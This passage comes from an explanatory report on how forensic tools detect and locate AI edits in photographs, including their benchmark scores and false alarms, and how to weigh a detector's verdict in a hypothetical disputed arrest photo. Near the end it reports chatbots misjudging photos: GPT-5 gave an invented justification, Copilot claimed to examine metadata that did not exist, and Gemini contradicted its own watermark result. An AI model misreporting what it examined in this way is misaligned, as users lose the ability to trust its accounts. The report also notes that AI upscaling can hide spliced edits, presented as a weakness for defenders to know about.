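| CAT-Net | Pixels and the compression data in a JPEG file | Map of altered pixels | The double-compression gaps disappear everywhere |
| TruFor | Pixels | Map, confidence map and one score | The noise pattern no longer differs between face and background |
| AEROBLADE | Pixels, plus a generator's encoder and decoder | One score | Should help it, since the whole picture has already been through a decoder |
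| Zhang and colleagues' localizer | Pixels | Map of altered pixels | Depends on whether the background also becomes hard to rebuild |
| Detector built on a vision model | A small copy of the picture | One score | Leaves a redraw to find, but no location |

Whole-image detectors, meanwhile, have a signal to detect, which Nguyen, Wang and colleagues identify through an experiment in *Seeing the Edit* (2026). They retrained several localizers, including TruFor, on pictures edited with Google's Nano Banana, an instruction editor. They then made two test versions of each of 630 edits. In one, they restored the original pixels in the edited area, which left a redrawn picture with no edit. In the other, they pasted only the edited area into the untouched photograph.

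On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the retrained TruFor scored 0.82 at telling source pictures from versions whose edit had been undone, but only 0.72 when the edit was the only change, so it had mostly learned to recognise the editing model. Nguyen and colleagues also trained their own model to draw boxes around edits, and in 65% of the pictures that it flagged, the box covered the entire image. Nano Banana's pictures carry Google's SynthID watermark, and the researchers could not settle whether their detectors had picked up the watermark, the redraw or both.

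Nebioglu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the opposite approach. One detector that relies on fine detail flagged about nine in ten unedited real photographs after they had passed through the encoder and decoder. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the mask in ordinary AI edits, leaving the fake content unchanged, most detectors, including two commercial services, fell to little better than guessing.

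Detectors built on large vision models are less sensitive to the round trip itself. Cozzolino and colleagues' detector accepted 97.9% of real photographs before the round trip and 95.5% after it. This avoids flagging real photographs that someone has only passed through AI software, but it also means that a very light redraw may go unnoticed. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) found that such detectors barely registered the round trip and also struggled with local edits. It suggests that the genuine area dominates the average and hides the small altered one.

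Full regeneration may not remove every difference between the face and its surroundings. *LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the edited and unedited parts of pictures from Qwen-Image-Edit and found the edited parts duller and darker on average. *DiffusionPrint* (Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos, 2026) trains a program to ignore what the decoder does to a real background and respond only to content that a model invented, which improved localizers on regenerated images. These approaches rely on a weaker difference than the one between camera pixels and generated pixels, and the programs have to learn it from examples of AI editing.

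### Shadows, reflections and perspective

An analyst can check whether the scene is physically possible without knowing the pixels' history. Parallel edges, such as the sides of the house, should converge towards one point in the photograph. Lines drawn from objects to the tips of their shadows should be consistent with one light position. Lines from objects to their reflections in a flat mirror should also meet at one point. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) describes a picture in which three girls' shadows fall behind them while a tree's shadow falls to the side.

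These checks survive compression and full regeneration, and a lawyer or juror can follow them with a ruler. But generators are improving. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) found that OpenAI's DALL·E 2 drew shadows that were plausible locally but inconsistent across the scene, and warned that later models might draw them correctly. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) showed that generated images could still be identified from their geometry alone. Newer systems such as *ClueAegis* (2026) automatically outline objects and shadows and compare them.

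All of this work concerns scenes that a model wholly or largely invented. An edited photograph keeps the perspective and most of the light of the real scene. The checks could expose a person added to the steps without the right shadow, or a shadow that remains after a person is removed. They are nearly useless against a changed expression, because the face still casts much the same shadow.

### Comparing with a reference original

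An examiner who has the untouched camera file can subtract it from the published image. The examiner first crops and resizes the original to match the published version and corrects for the brightening. The subtraction then gives a map of everything else that changed. In a spliced edit, the map is black except for the face.

When an edit regenerates the whole image, the difference map shows changes everywhere, so the examiner has to choose a threshold below which differences do not count. This often works because, according to *Déjà-VAE*, intended edits tend to be strong and localized, while unintended drift is small and widespread. But a threshold that is too low marks the entire picture, and one that is too high could miss an edit as small as a single tear.

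Nguyen and colleagues automated this procedure to label their pictures. They combined a colour comparison with two measures of structure and visual similarity. Two people checked a sample of 200 maps and rated 84.5% usable, but most of those were only partly right, typically because the marked area extended beyond the edit or missed a small piece of it. So even with the exact source photograph, software can mark the edge of an edit imprecisely. It is much easier to judge by eye whether the man is weeping in one version and calm in the other.

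Subtracting one image from another to find an edit works only when both come from the same photograph. The neighbour's phone video of the arrest, or a press photographer's picture of Trump and Xi from another angle, has different pixels throughout, so people have to compare the content instead, such as the expression, the gloves and who is standing where.

An examiner can check for traces left by the camera to work out which of two files came first. If one file has a camera's sensor noise and interpolation pattern and the other does not, the file without them is probably the redrawn one. Social media copies are poorly suited to this test because platforms resize and compress uploads. The police would need to hand over the camera file and about twenty other pictures from the same camera so that the examiner could measure its sensor pattern. The examiner should also test each region separately,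 because most of a spliced file's pixels come from the camera and the file would pass if judged as a whole.

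## How accurately detectors find small edits

Researchers test forensic tools on thousands of AI edits they make themselves, so they know which pixels changed. Published scores for marking the altered area range from 0.00 to 0.97, and the scores of a single program, CAT-Net, cover most of that range. Test conditions explain more of the variation than the quality of the tools does. Before any of the scores can help with a disputed photograph, someone has to work out which test conditions the photograph matches.

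### What the scores measure

Most studies grade a localizer by its F1 score. Suppose an altered face covers 20,000 pixels of a million-pixel photograph, and a localizer marks 25,000 pixels, of which 18,000 lie on the face. It found 90% of the altered pixels, and 72% of the pixels it marked were altered. F1 is twice the product of those two shares divided by their sum, which here gives 0.80. The score ranges from 0, when the marked area misses the edit completely, to 1, when it matches the edit exactly.

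Other studies report intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the marked area and the altered area divided by the total area the two cover. In the example, that is 18,000 out of 27,000 pixels, or 0.67. IoU is lower than F1 for any outline that is neither perfect nor a complete miss, so an IoU of 0.67 in one study may be as good as an F1 of 0.80 in another.

A localizer that marks nothing classifies 98% of this photograph's pixels correctly but scores 0 on both measures. Wu and colleagues consider plain pixel accuracy misleading because the large untouched background dominates it.

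Whole-image detectors need a different measure, AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered image a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

The F1 scores in several of these studies come only from edited pictures, so they don't measure how often a localizer would mark an unedited face.

### Pasted edits and redrawn pictures

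*TGIF2*, a dataset by Mareen and colleagues, provides the cleanest comparison between spliced and fully regenerated edits. They selected an object or a random rectangle in each of 3,124 photographs of everyday scenes and had image models redraw it, three times per model with different settings. The models usually replaced an object with another of the same kind, such as one cat with another. They used Adobe Firefly, two versions of Stable Diffusion and three versions of FLUX.1, a newer open model. For most models, they saved each edit twice, once pasted into the original photograph and once exactly as the model produced it. They kept about a tenth of the dataset for testing.

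On the spliced edits, CAT-Net averaged an F1 of 0.89, TruFor 0.75 and a third localizer, MMFusion, 0.64. The other five localizers averaged 0.18 or less, even though spliced edits are the easier kind to locate. Adobe Firefly was the only commercial editor tested. Photoshop pastes Firefly's edits into the original image, so the better tools located them well, with CAT-Net scoring 0.86 and TruFor 0.79.

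On the fully regenerated edits, CAT-Net fell to 0.02 and TruFor, the best of the eight detectors, fell to 0.14. Since the two versions of a picture usually contain the same new object in the same place, the drop must come from the loss of the camera's traces, not from the content of the edit.

This is strong evidence about how the saving method affects localizers, but weaker evidence about altered official images, because swapping one cat for another is quite different from making a calm man appear to weep. The Firefly edits also date from early 2024. Mareen and colleagues left out the paid version of FLUX.1 because outsiders have little control over a model they can reach only through a company's servers, and cannot easily reproduce the results. Most commercial editors have the same problem, which helps explain why academic tests tend to use open ones.

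### Retraining and unfamiliar editors

Detectors can still locate edits in fully regenerated pictures. When Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor on regenerated pictures from all five models, its average F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.78, and MMFusion reached 0.74. The retrained TruFor did best on one of the FLUX.1 versions, at 0.87 for edited objects, and worst on Stable Diffusion 2, at 0.49. The researchers found that picture quality did not explain the difference.

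The improvement depends on training the detector on edits made by the same model. A version of TruFor retrained only on objects redrawn by FLUX.1 had an IoU of 0.70 to 0.83 on new pictures of that kind. Its IoU was 0.14 on edits made by Stable Diffusion XL and 0.07 on those made by Stable Diffusion 2.

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, found the same pattern in a different collection, OpenSDI. Four localizers trained on edits by Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored between 0.64 and 0.76 on further edits by that model, but only between 0.08 and 0.18 on edits by FLUX.1.

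Lee and colleagues blame the way researchers usually train localizers. The training data labels every pixel outside the mask as genuine, but an image model often leaves traces there too. The localizer therefore learns to ignore evidence that might have carried over to other generators, and relies on quirks of the one it trained on. Their own program, ReGFLoW, is trained without masks, using only whole pictures labelled as genuine or fake. Its clues to where an edit lies are the errors that appear when Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder rebuild the picture.

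ReGFLoW is less accurate on familiar edits, with an F1 of 0.49, but falls only to 0.29 on FLUX.1. That is higher than the rival localizers' scores, though a map with an F1 of 0.29 is still mostly wrong. Averaged over all four unfamiliar generators, MaskCLIP, the best of the conventionally trained programs, remained slightly ahead, at 0.42 against 0.39. When Lee and colleagues made ReGFLoW's training more varied by replacing some of its pictures with Stable Diffusion XL edits, keeping the total number the same, its score on FLUX.1 rose from 0.24 to 0.31.

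Instruction editors cause the same problem. Wu and colleagues built *LocateEdit-Bench* from 231,000 edits by four open editors released in 2025 (Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL). The edits add an object, swap one object for another, or change an attribute such as colour. When the localizers were trained on pictures from all four editors, the best averaged an F1 of 0.87 on 24,000 test pictures. When they were trained on one editor and tested on the others, every localizer became substantially less accurate. BAGEL's edits were the hardest to find.

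The scores for ReGFLoW's rivals also show how much a benchmark score can depend on preparation. Zhang and colleagues tested their localizer on a small collection called CocoGlide and reported an F1 of 0.94 for their own program and 0.88 for MaskCLIP. Lee and colleagues trained MaskCLIP on OpenSDI pictures and tested it on CocoGlide without adjustment, and it scored 0.08. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their own program to each collection before testing it, and may well have done the same with the competing programs. A forensic examiner with one disputed photograph and no idea which editor produced it would also have to use a detector without adjustment, as Lee and colleagues did.

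The adjustment also inflates Zhang and colleagues' headline result, an average F1 of 0.855 across four collections of AI edits. The program scored between 0.90 and 0.96 on the three collections where it had first trained on similar edits. It scored 0.62 on OpenSDI, where it trained on edits from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and was tested on edits from five generators.

One study contradicts the rest. For *DiffSeg30k*, Ci, Peng and colleagues (2025) used eight image models to edit 30,000 pictures, up to three times each. They then took general-purpose networks that outline objects in photographs and trained them to outline the edits instead. One of these, SegFormer, reached an IoU of 0.96. When tested on edits by two models left out of its training, it still scored between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the pair.

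Training on six generators instead of one probably helped, as Lee and colleagues' experiment with extra training sources would suggest. The edits may also have been easier to find. Ci and colleagues contrast their collection with tools that regenerate every pixel, so their pictures may resemble the spliced half of *TGIF2*, on which CAT-Net did well without retraining. About half of the pictures they edited were already AI-generated, and those are a poor model of photographs from a police officer's camera. Their result is a good reason to think that varied training can overcome the problem of unfamiliar editors, but it doesn't show this for redrawn photographs.

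Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos replaced TruFor's camera-noise pattern with one learned from AI edits. This raised localization scores by up to 28% on regenerated pictures with kinds of masks absent from the retraining. They also report gains on model designs that their program had not been trained on.

The examiner of a disputed official image usually doesn't know which editing tool was used, and a localizer's training data can't include edits from tools released later. Even when the examiner knows the tool, retraining the localizer on its edits may not help. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained TruFor on Nano Banana edits, it mostly learned to recognise that the tool had redrawn the image, not which parts it had edited.

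### Objects, backgrounds and faces

A localizer can also score well by guessing which part of a picture somebody would want to edit. Mareen and colleagues tested for this by including edits to random rectangles. One of their example photographs shows a tennis racket with a sign in the background. When the generative model redrew the racket, the version of TruFor that they had retrained on edited objects correctly marked the racket. When the generative model instead redrew a random rectangle that changed the sign, the retrained TruFor missed the rectangle and marked the unedited racket again.

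The bias appears across the whole test set. After training only on edited objects, MMFusion had an average IoU of 0.55 on edited objects and 0.42 on random rectangles. Adding rectangles to its training raised the scores to 0.62 on objects and 0.70 on rectangles.

The high scores in *LocateEdit-Bench* are open to doubt because of how Wu and colleagues defined the correct answer. Editors that follow written instructions don't produce a mask of the changed area, so they used a program to outline the object named in each instruction. That outline marks the object rather than the pixels that changed. The best localizer in their test was SegFormer, the same kind of general-purpose outlining network that Ci and colleagues used, and it beat programs built for forensics. Wu and colleagues conclude that localizers need to understand the content of a scene. But SegFormer is at least as likely to have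 done well because the correct answers were outlines of objects. All the test pictures were edited, so a program that always outlined the most likely target would rarely lose points.

Relying on a biased localizer would be dangerous in the case of the invented arrest photograph. The man's face is the most prominent part of the picture, so the program might mark it as edited whether or not anyone had changed it. If the press officer had left the face alone and erased a third officer from the shadows behind him, the program could mark the wrong place.

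These studies tested localizers less on faces than on objects, and the results on faces were poor. Lee and colleagues ran the localizers, without adjustment, on DOLOS, a collection of AI-altered faces. According to Ci and colleagues, its edits affect set regions such as the eyes or nose. ReGFLoW scored 0.21, MaskCLIP 0.13 and TruFor 0.08. The programs had been trained on general photographs and on a different image model, so the low scores may reflect unfamiliar pictures as much as any special difficulty with faces. Still, these are the closest results to a test on altered expressions, and they don't support relying on a localizer to find one.

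### How much of the picture changed

Whole-image detectors have the most trouble with small edits. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini et al., 2025) measured this by testing three detectors on 337,272 altered pictures and 30,620 genuine ones from three existing collections, including *TGIF2*. The detectors had trained only on genuine photographs and wholly AI-generated images, so the study measures how well general AI-image detectors handle local edits, not how well a detector could do with suitable training.

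When the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, all three detectors performed close to chance. Above 20% they improved substantially. The best one, which uses a large vision model called DINOv3, did as well as on wholly generated images only when the edit covered about 65% of the picture.

Five percent of an image is a large area for a face. The arrest photograph shows the man and both officers at full length. If his body fills four-fifths of the height of an ordinary landscape photograph, his face covers about 0.5% of the image. Even in a close shot of three people from the waist up, each face may cover less than 5%.

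Pandolfini and colleagues also sorted the results by editing model. The DINOv3 detector had an AUC of about 0.9 on four older tools for filling in parts of pictures, but only 0.41 to 0.45 on Adobe Firefly and FLUX.1, which is slightly worse than guessing. They attribute much of this gap to the newer models' better image quality, but edit size alone could produce nearly the same ranking. Edits by the older tools covered 56% of the picture on average, while those by Firefly and FLUX.1 covered 5.5%. Stable Diffusion 2, at 10% of the picture, scored 0.67, and Stable Diffusion XL, at 37%, scored 0.83.

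*TGIF2* separates the two explanations better, because Mareen and colleagues gave every model the same photographs and the same areas to redraw. They tested 17 whole-image detectors on the regenerated versions. B-Free, one of the best, had an AUC of 1.00 on objects edited with either version of Stable Diffusion and between 0.85 and 0.88 on those edited with FLUX.1. Eleven detectors exceeded 0.8 on at least one version of Stable Diffusion, but only four of them stayed above 0.8 on all the FLUX.1 pictures. So newer models are harder to detect, but by much less than the breakdown by Pandolfini and colleagues suggests.

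These scores are higher than the AUC of 0.52 that Pandolfini and colleagues also report for *TGIF2* as a whole, largely because the two teams included different pictures. Mareen and colleagues left spliced edits out of this test because whole-image detectors consistently fail on them. Pandolfini and colleagues used 112,464 pictures from the collection, which matches the number of objects that FLUX.1 redrew, and half of those edits are spliced. On an earlier, easier version of the collection, the DINOv3 detector had an AUC of 0.96 for pictures that Stable Diffusion 2 had fully regenerated, but 0.69 for all the altered pictures.

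The size of the face hardly matters to a detector when a model has redrawn the whole frame, but when software has pasted the face in, the evidence of editing is only in the face, which fills half of one percent of the frame.

Networks that outline edits can also classify whole images as edited or genuine. Ci and colleagues counted a picture as edited if their network marked more than 1% of it. With this rule, SegFormer classified 99.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 86% for an established whole-image detector. But the arrest photograph would count as unedited under the 1% rule even if the network outlined the new face perfectly. A lower limit would catch smaller edits but would also flag genuine photographs in which the network marks a few stray pixels.

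### What happens to the file afterwards

Most people see an official image after a website or social network has resized and compressed it. Researchers imitate this by resizing their test images or resaving them as JPEGs, usually at a quality setting between 60 and 80 out of 100.

Some of the highest scores fall sharply under this treatment. The IoU of Ci and colleagues' SegFormer fell from 0.96 to 0.29 at quality 80 and 0.26 at quality 60. Shrinking the pictures to 256 pixels reduced it to 0.36. DeepLabv3+, a second network, held up better, falling from 0.97 to 0.78 at quality 60. Ci and colleagues also trained both networks to name the model behind each edit, which would be useful evidence in a dispute. SegFormer's score on that task fell from 0.83 to 0.03 at quality 60.

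In *LocateEdit-Bench*, by contrast, SegFormer's F1 fell only from 0.87 to 0.83 when images were compressed to quality 75, and by about as much when they were slightly blurred. This may be because the two versions of SegFormer had learned different things. Compression destroys faint traces in the pixels but leaves the outlines of objects almost intact, so it would hardly affect a network that had partly learned to guess which object somebody would edit. If so, the smaller drop does not make the score more trustworthy.

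Training also affects how well detectors handle compression. Pandolfini and colleagues trained theirs on pictures that had gone through several rounds of JPEG compression. On pictures fully regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2, the AUC of their DINOv3 detector fell only from 0.96 to 0.93 at JPEG quality 60, while that of PatchCraft, an older detector, fell from 0.98 to 0.60. PatchCraft was the strongest of the 17 detectors that Mareen and colleagues tested on uncompressed *TGIF2* pictures, with an average AUC of 0.95. Someone choosing a detector from those results alone would have picked one that does little better than chance on an ordinary compressed copy.

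AI upscaling reduces localizers' accuracy even more. Upscalers enlarge a picture and invent plausible fine detail, and many people use them just to improve a blurry photograph. Mareen and colleagues enlarged their spliced pictures to four times the size with Real-ESRGAN, a popular free upscaler, and then shrank them back. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.07, and TruFor's from 0.78 to 0.22. Doing the same with ordinary resizing software left CAT-Net at 0.73, so most of the loss came from the invented detail, which in effect turned the spliced edits into regenerated ones.

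Upscaling affected whole-image detectors less uniformly. PatchCraft fell from 0.95 to 0.48, while B-Free fell only from 0.92 to 0.84. One detector trained on pictures from the open web improved from 0.65 to 0.83.

An upscaler would be an easy way to hide a spliced edit, and a press officer who used one could offer the innocent and possibly true explanation that the original was blurred.

### Why one tool can score both 0.89 and 0.02

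CAT-Net's two averages on *TGIF2* are both correct. They differ because CAT-Net looks for differences in compression, which exist in spliced edits but not in regenerated ones. For several tools, the table gives results for an easier condition and a harder one. Scores in different rows are not comparable if they use different measures.

| Easier and harder condition | Tool and measure | Easier | Harder | Study |
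|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit pasted in; whole picture redrawn | CAT-Net, F1 | 0.89 | 0.02 | Mareen and colleagues |
| Edit pasted in; whole picture redrawn | TruFor, F1 | 0.75 | 0.14 | Mareen and colleagues |
| Editor seen in training (FLUX.1); unseen (Stable Diffusion 2 and XL) | Retrained TruFor, IoU | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.14 | Mareen and colleagues |
| Editor seen in training (Stable Diffusion 1.5); unseen (FLUX.1) | MaskCLIP, F1 | 0.76 | 0.18 | Lee and colleagues |
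| All eight editors seen in training; two unseen | SegFormer, IoU | 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.95 | Ci and colleagues |
| Edits averaging over half the picture; edits averaging 5.5% | DINOv3 detector, AUC | 0.86 | 0.52 | Pandolfini and colleagues |
| Clean file; JPEG quality 60 | SegFormer, IoU | 0.96 | 0.26 | Ci and colleagues |
| Clean file; JPEG quality 75 | SegFormer, F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | Wu and colleagues |
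| Clean file; after AI upscaling | CAT-Net, F1 | 0.87 | 0.07 | Mareen and colleagues |

Most of these experiments vary one condition at a time, but the harder conditions often occur together. For example, a social network may compress a picture after an unfamiliar instruction editor has made a small edit to it. The table has no score for that combination, but detectors are unlikely to do better on it than on the hardest of the three conditions alone.

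In the arrest example, the result would depend on choices the man's lawyer cannot see. If the press officer used Photoshop's masked editing and the force hands over the file exactly as the software saved it, CAT-Net has a good chance of outlining the new face. If the press officer typed "make him weep" into an instruction editor and the lawyer has only the copy posted online, CAT-Net will probably mark nothing. It should also mark nothing on an unedited photograph, so the lawyer could not tell from a blank result whether the photograph had been edited.

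## What a detector's verdict proves about one disputed image

Suppose the man's lawyer next tries a whole-image detector, and it flags the arrest photograph as altered. The tool flags 80% of altered images and 5% of genuine ones (both figures are illustrative). Those rates describe how often it flags images already known to be altered or genuine, so the 5% rate doesn't mean the photograph is 95% likely to be altered. The lawyer needs to know how likely a flagged image is to be altered, which the two rates alone don't show.

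### From error rates to a probability

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. For a flag, it is the chance of a flag if the picture is altered divided by the chance if it is genuine, which here is 0.80 divided by 0.05, or 16. By Bayes' rule, the odds of alteration after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

If an agency altered 200 of the 10,000 pictures it published, and a detector flags 160 of those and 490 of the 9,800 genuine ones, only about 25% of the 650 flagged pictures are altered. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of alteration by 16, from 1:49 to 16:49. If the odds were already even, perhaps because a credible witness contradicted the picture, the same flag would raise them to 16:1, a 94% chance of alteration.

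The detector passes 20% of altered pictures and 95% of genuine ones, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.21. If the picture was equally likely to be altered or genuine before the test, a clean result still leaves a 17% chance that it is altered.

The 80% catch rate is also an average over every kind of edit. The man's face fills about half a percent of the frame, and Pandolfini and colleagues found that detectors performed close to chance on edits ten times that size. If the detector catches only 10% of such small edits, the ratio for a flag is 2, and a clean result is almost no evidence that the image is unaltered.

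| Chance of alteration before the test | After a flag (catches 80%) | After a clean result (catches 80%) | After a flag (catches 10%) | After a clean result (catches 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% | 4% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% | 18% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% | 67% | 49% |

A detector's result cannot establish how likely it was, before the test, that the image had been altered, and people in a dispute disagree about that. A juror who trusts the police might put the probability at 2% before the detector flags the image and 25% afterward, while the lawyer starts at 50% and ends at 94%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same flag. Bringing the juror to 94% would take a result with a likelihood ratio of nearly 800.

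Forensic scientists widely regard the likelihood ratio as the proper way to state the value of evidence, according to *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), a paper on fake voice recordings. Using this ratio separates the examiner's job, which is to produce it, from the decision about the case. The paper adds that a detection score between 0 and 1 may look like a probability but is not a likelihood ratio.

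Online disputes usually depend on a detector's score. In 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter false claims that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Social media users ran it through the commercial detector Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and some cited this as proof of his death. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, that comparison with other pictures of the café confirmed the video was real. A filter or light edit that blurred the background had apparently caused the error.

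Even a perfectly calibrated score of 96.9% depends on the share of fakes among the examples used to calibrate it. If half were fake, that score would be about 31 times as likely for a fake as for a real example. Where only 2% of videos are fake, a video with that score would have a 39% chance of being fake. According to *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), people read these scores as degrees of trust, while researchers mostly report accuracy and rarely check whether the percentages hold up on images from new generators.

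### Why published error rates may not apply

A likelihood ratio depends on error rates measured on images other than the disputed one. Not knowing which tool edited the image can reduce the ratio sharply. *Déjà-VAE* tested a reconstruction-error detector, which relies on a generator's decoder. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of genuine photographs, the detector caught 94% to 100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the decoder that had made them. With a near-identical version of that decoder, it caught 7% to 42%. The ratio therefore drops from about 20 to between 1.4 and 8. Those images were wholly generated, which makes them easier to catch than small edits.

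When an image was altered with a tool the detector wasn't trained on, the detector mostly errs by missing the alteration. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) finds that most detectors tend to call fake images real when the test images differ from the training images. It corrects this by shifting the detector's scores using a small sample of the new kind of image, which a lawyer with only one photograph doesn't have.

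Detectors also often misjudge copies of an image. For *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues ran six detectors on 9,646 copies of 162 viral images, some real and some fake. Tested on one randomly chosen copy, the detectors averaged 63.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine images passed. If the two error rates were equal, a "fake" verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

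Using the earliest known copy raised the average to 67.3%. Choosing the largest copy helped less, since it may be an enlarged version of a heavily compressed one. The best method weighted each copy's score by the copy's estimated quality and reached 70% to 71%.

A flawed benchmark can make a detector's score misleading. *Déjà-VAE* found that every genuine picture in Chameleon, a popular collection of images from the web, is 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated pictures is. A program that measured nothing but width would therefore score almost perfectly. On another collection, which of two detectors scored higher depended on how the researchers resized the genuine photographs.

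Disputed pictures are also unusual because someone picked them out for looking fake. That person probably noticed waxy skin, odd lighting or blur, and a detector may react to the same features. The relevant false-alarm rate is therefore the one for genuine photographs that look equally odd. If that rate is 20% instead of 5%, the ratio falls from 16 to 4.

Choosing which detector's result to publish can also distort the evidence. If a critic tries five independent detectors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 23% chance that at least one will flag a genuine photograph. If the critic publishes only that flag, readers will assume the likelihood ratio is 16, as it would be for a single detector, when it is about 4. An agency can likewise try several detectors and publish only the one clean result.

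### False alarms on genuine photographs

Blachez and colleagues took 15 authentic photographs related to the US-Iran war, mostly from news agencies and newspapers, and made two altered versions of each with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. For the light edit, they asked for better lighting and a blur over unnecessary background elements. The heavy edit changed the photograph's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each of five commercial detectors.

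| Detector | Genuine photographs flagged, of 15 | Lightly edited, of 15 | Heavily edited, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |

(The audit gives Hive's last result as nine pictures but also as 73%, which would be eleven.)

ScamAI wrongly flagged 40% of the genuine photographs, although its website advertises 95.3% accuracy. Its co-founder said detectors generally need high-resolution pictures. ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed resizing, compression, and the blur, high contrast and unusual lighting common in pictures from conflict zones. Photographs of night-time arrests often have the same qualities.

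Fifteen genuine photographs are too few to establish a detector's false-alarm rate. A tool that wrongly flags 18% of genuine photographs would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 15, so the perfect scores of Hive and Sightengine on these photographs are weak evidence that their false-alarm rates are low. Sightengine also missed ten of the 15 heavy edits, which suggests that it avoids false alarms partly by rarely flagging anything.

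A camera's own processing can trigger a detector even when no one has edited the image. *Deepfakes* (2025) compared photographs of identical scenes taken with an iPhone 13 mini in good and poor light. In poor light, the phone automatically merges and enhances its exposures, and the accuracy of a detector that relies on fine detail fell by 50%. The test was small and used only one phone. Generative AI inside the camera makes edited and unedited images even harder to tell apart, because a picture can then contain AI-generated detail before anyone has edited it. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) deals with this problem.

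Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detection tool labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google then updated the tool. The denials don't prove that the labels were wrong, but the finding is a reason to rely less on the label in the White House column case, from the same month, and more on the mismatched steps.

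### When detectors disagree

In the NewsGuard audit, the tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 pictures. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of what should be flagged. Sightengine's founder said that its basic model is meant to flag images that are fully generated or heavily edited, whereas ScamAI's co-founder said that any AI filter on a real photograph counts as manipulation. A lawyer who gets three flags and two clean results therefore can't rely on the majority result.

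Many people now ask chatbots whether an image is AI-generated. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on ten genuine press photographs. Every chatbot labelled at least one photograph AI-generated, and one chatbot mislabelled six, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. Some gave different answers for a downloaded photograph and a screenshot of it. GPT-5 justified one wrong answer by saying it had found no copy of the picture in reputable news outlets, although a Reuters photographer had taken it. Copilot described examining metadata in a screenshot that had none.

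Those models are old by now, but later tests are not reassuring either. *Beyond Generation* (2026) asked six chatbot models to identify AI-made faces from seven generators, and on average they identified 50.4% of the faces made by Gemini 3. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often a chatbot calls genuine faces fake. If it does so half the time, its answer is worthless, but if it does so only 5% of the time, the ratio is about 10.

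Over five months, Full Fact asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about viral claims and recorded 39 major errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact had published a correction. Google replied that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website answered correctly when the company retried the claims. The error rate can't be calculated because Full Fact does not state how many answers were right.

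Chatbots do better when they can check for their own company's watermarks. Gemini recognised all five pictures from Google's image generator that NewsGuard gave it after removing the visible watermark. But a chatbot can misreport even this evidence, as The Intercept found with the White House arrest picture. Schenk's *Warning* (2026) describes a chat in which Gemini contradicted its earlier watermark result for the same video file.

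### "AI was used" and "the meaning was changed"

Even if the detector is right that the arrest photograph passed through an AI tool, the press officer may have used the tool only to brighten the picture. Mareen and colleagues note that such an edit can be enough to trigger a whole-image detector.

Judging roughly from the NewsGuard table, a detector's flag on an edited photograph adds little evidence that the edit changed the photograph's meaning. ScamAI flagged 14 of the lightly edited pictures and 12 of the heavily edited ones, so its flag was no evidence of a changed meaning. ZeroGPT, AI or Not and Sightengine flagged 1.15 to 1.25 times as many heavy edits as light ones, so their flags were almost as uninformative. A higher score would not help, because the score reflects traces of processing, and an AI model can leave as many traces when it adjusts the lighting as when it adds tears.

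Not all of the audit's light edits would be harmless in an official photograph. Removing "unnecessary" background elements, for example, might remove the third officer on the steps. Young and colleagues expect cosmetic changes to become difficult to distinguish from editorial ones as phones and editing software add AI improvements to most pictures.

### The role Microsoft gives detectors

Young and colleagues recommend using detectors alongside signed provenance and watermarks. They see detectors as a last resort when a picture carries neither, and as the main defence against people who use openly available models that add no marks. They think the tools should be used by forensic experts who know how they fail. They estimate that a proprietary detector could be about 95% accurate on images from known generators if nobody has tried to fool it, but note that filled-in parts of images are harder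 to detect. They also cite research that found that fewer than 70% of the flags raised by off-the-shelf detectors were correct on a challenging benchmark. That share would be lower still in an agency's archive with few altered pictures.

Someone who can see a detector's score can keep adjusting a picture until the score drops. The report therefore suggests giving access only to trusted partners, limiting how often they can query the tool, and showing them "fake" or "real" without the score. These are sensible security measures, but the man's lawyer could not run the tool to check its verdict. Without the score, an examiner also can't tell a borderline flag from a strong one.

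### Combining many signs

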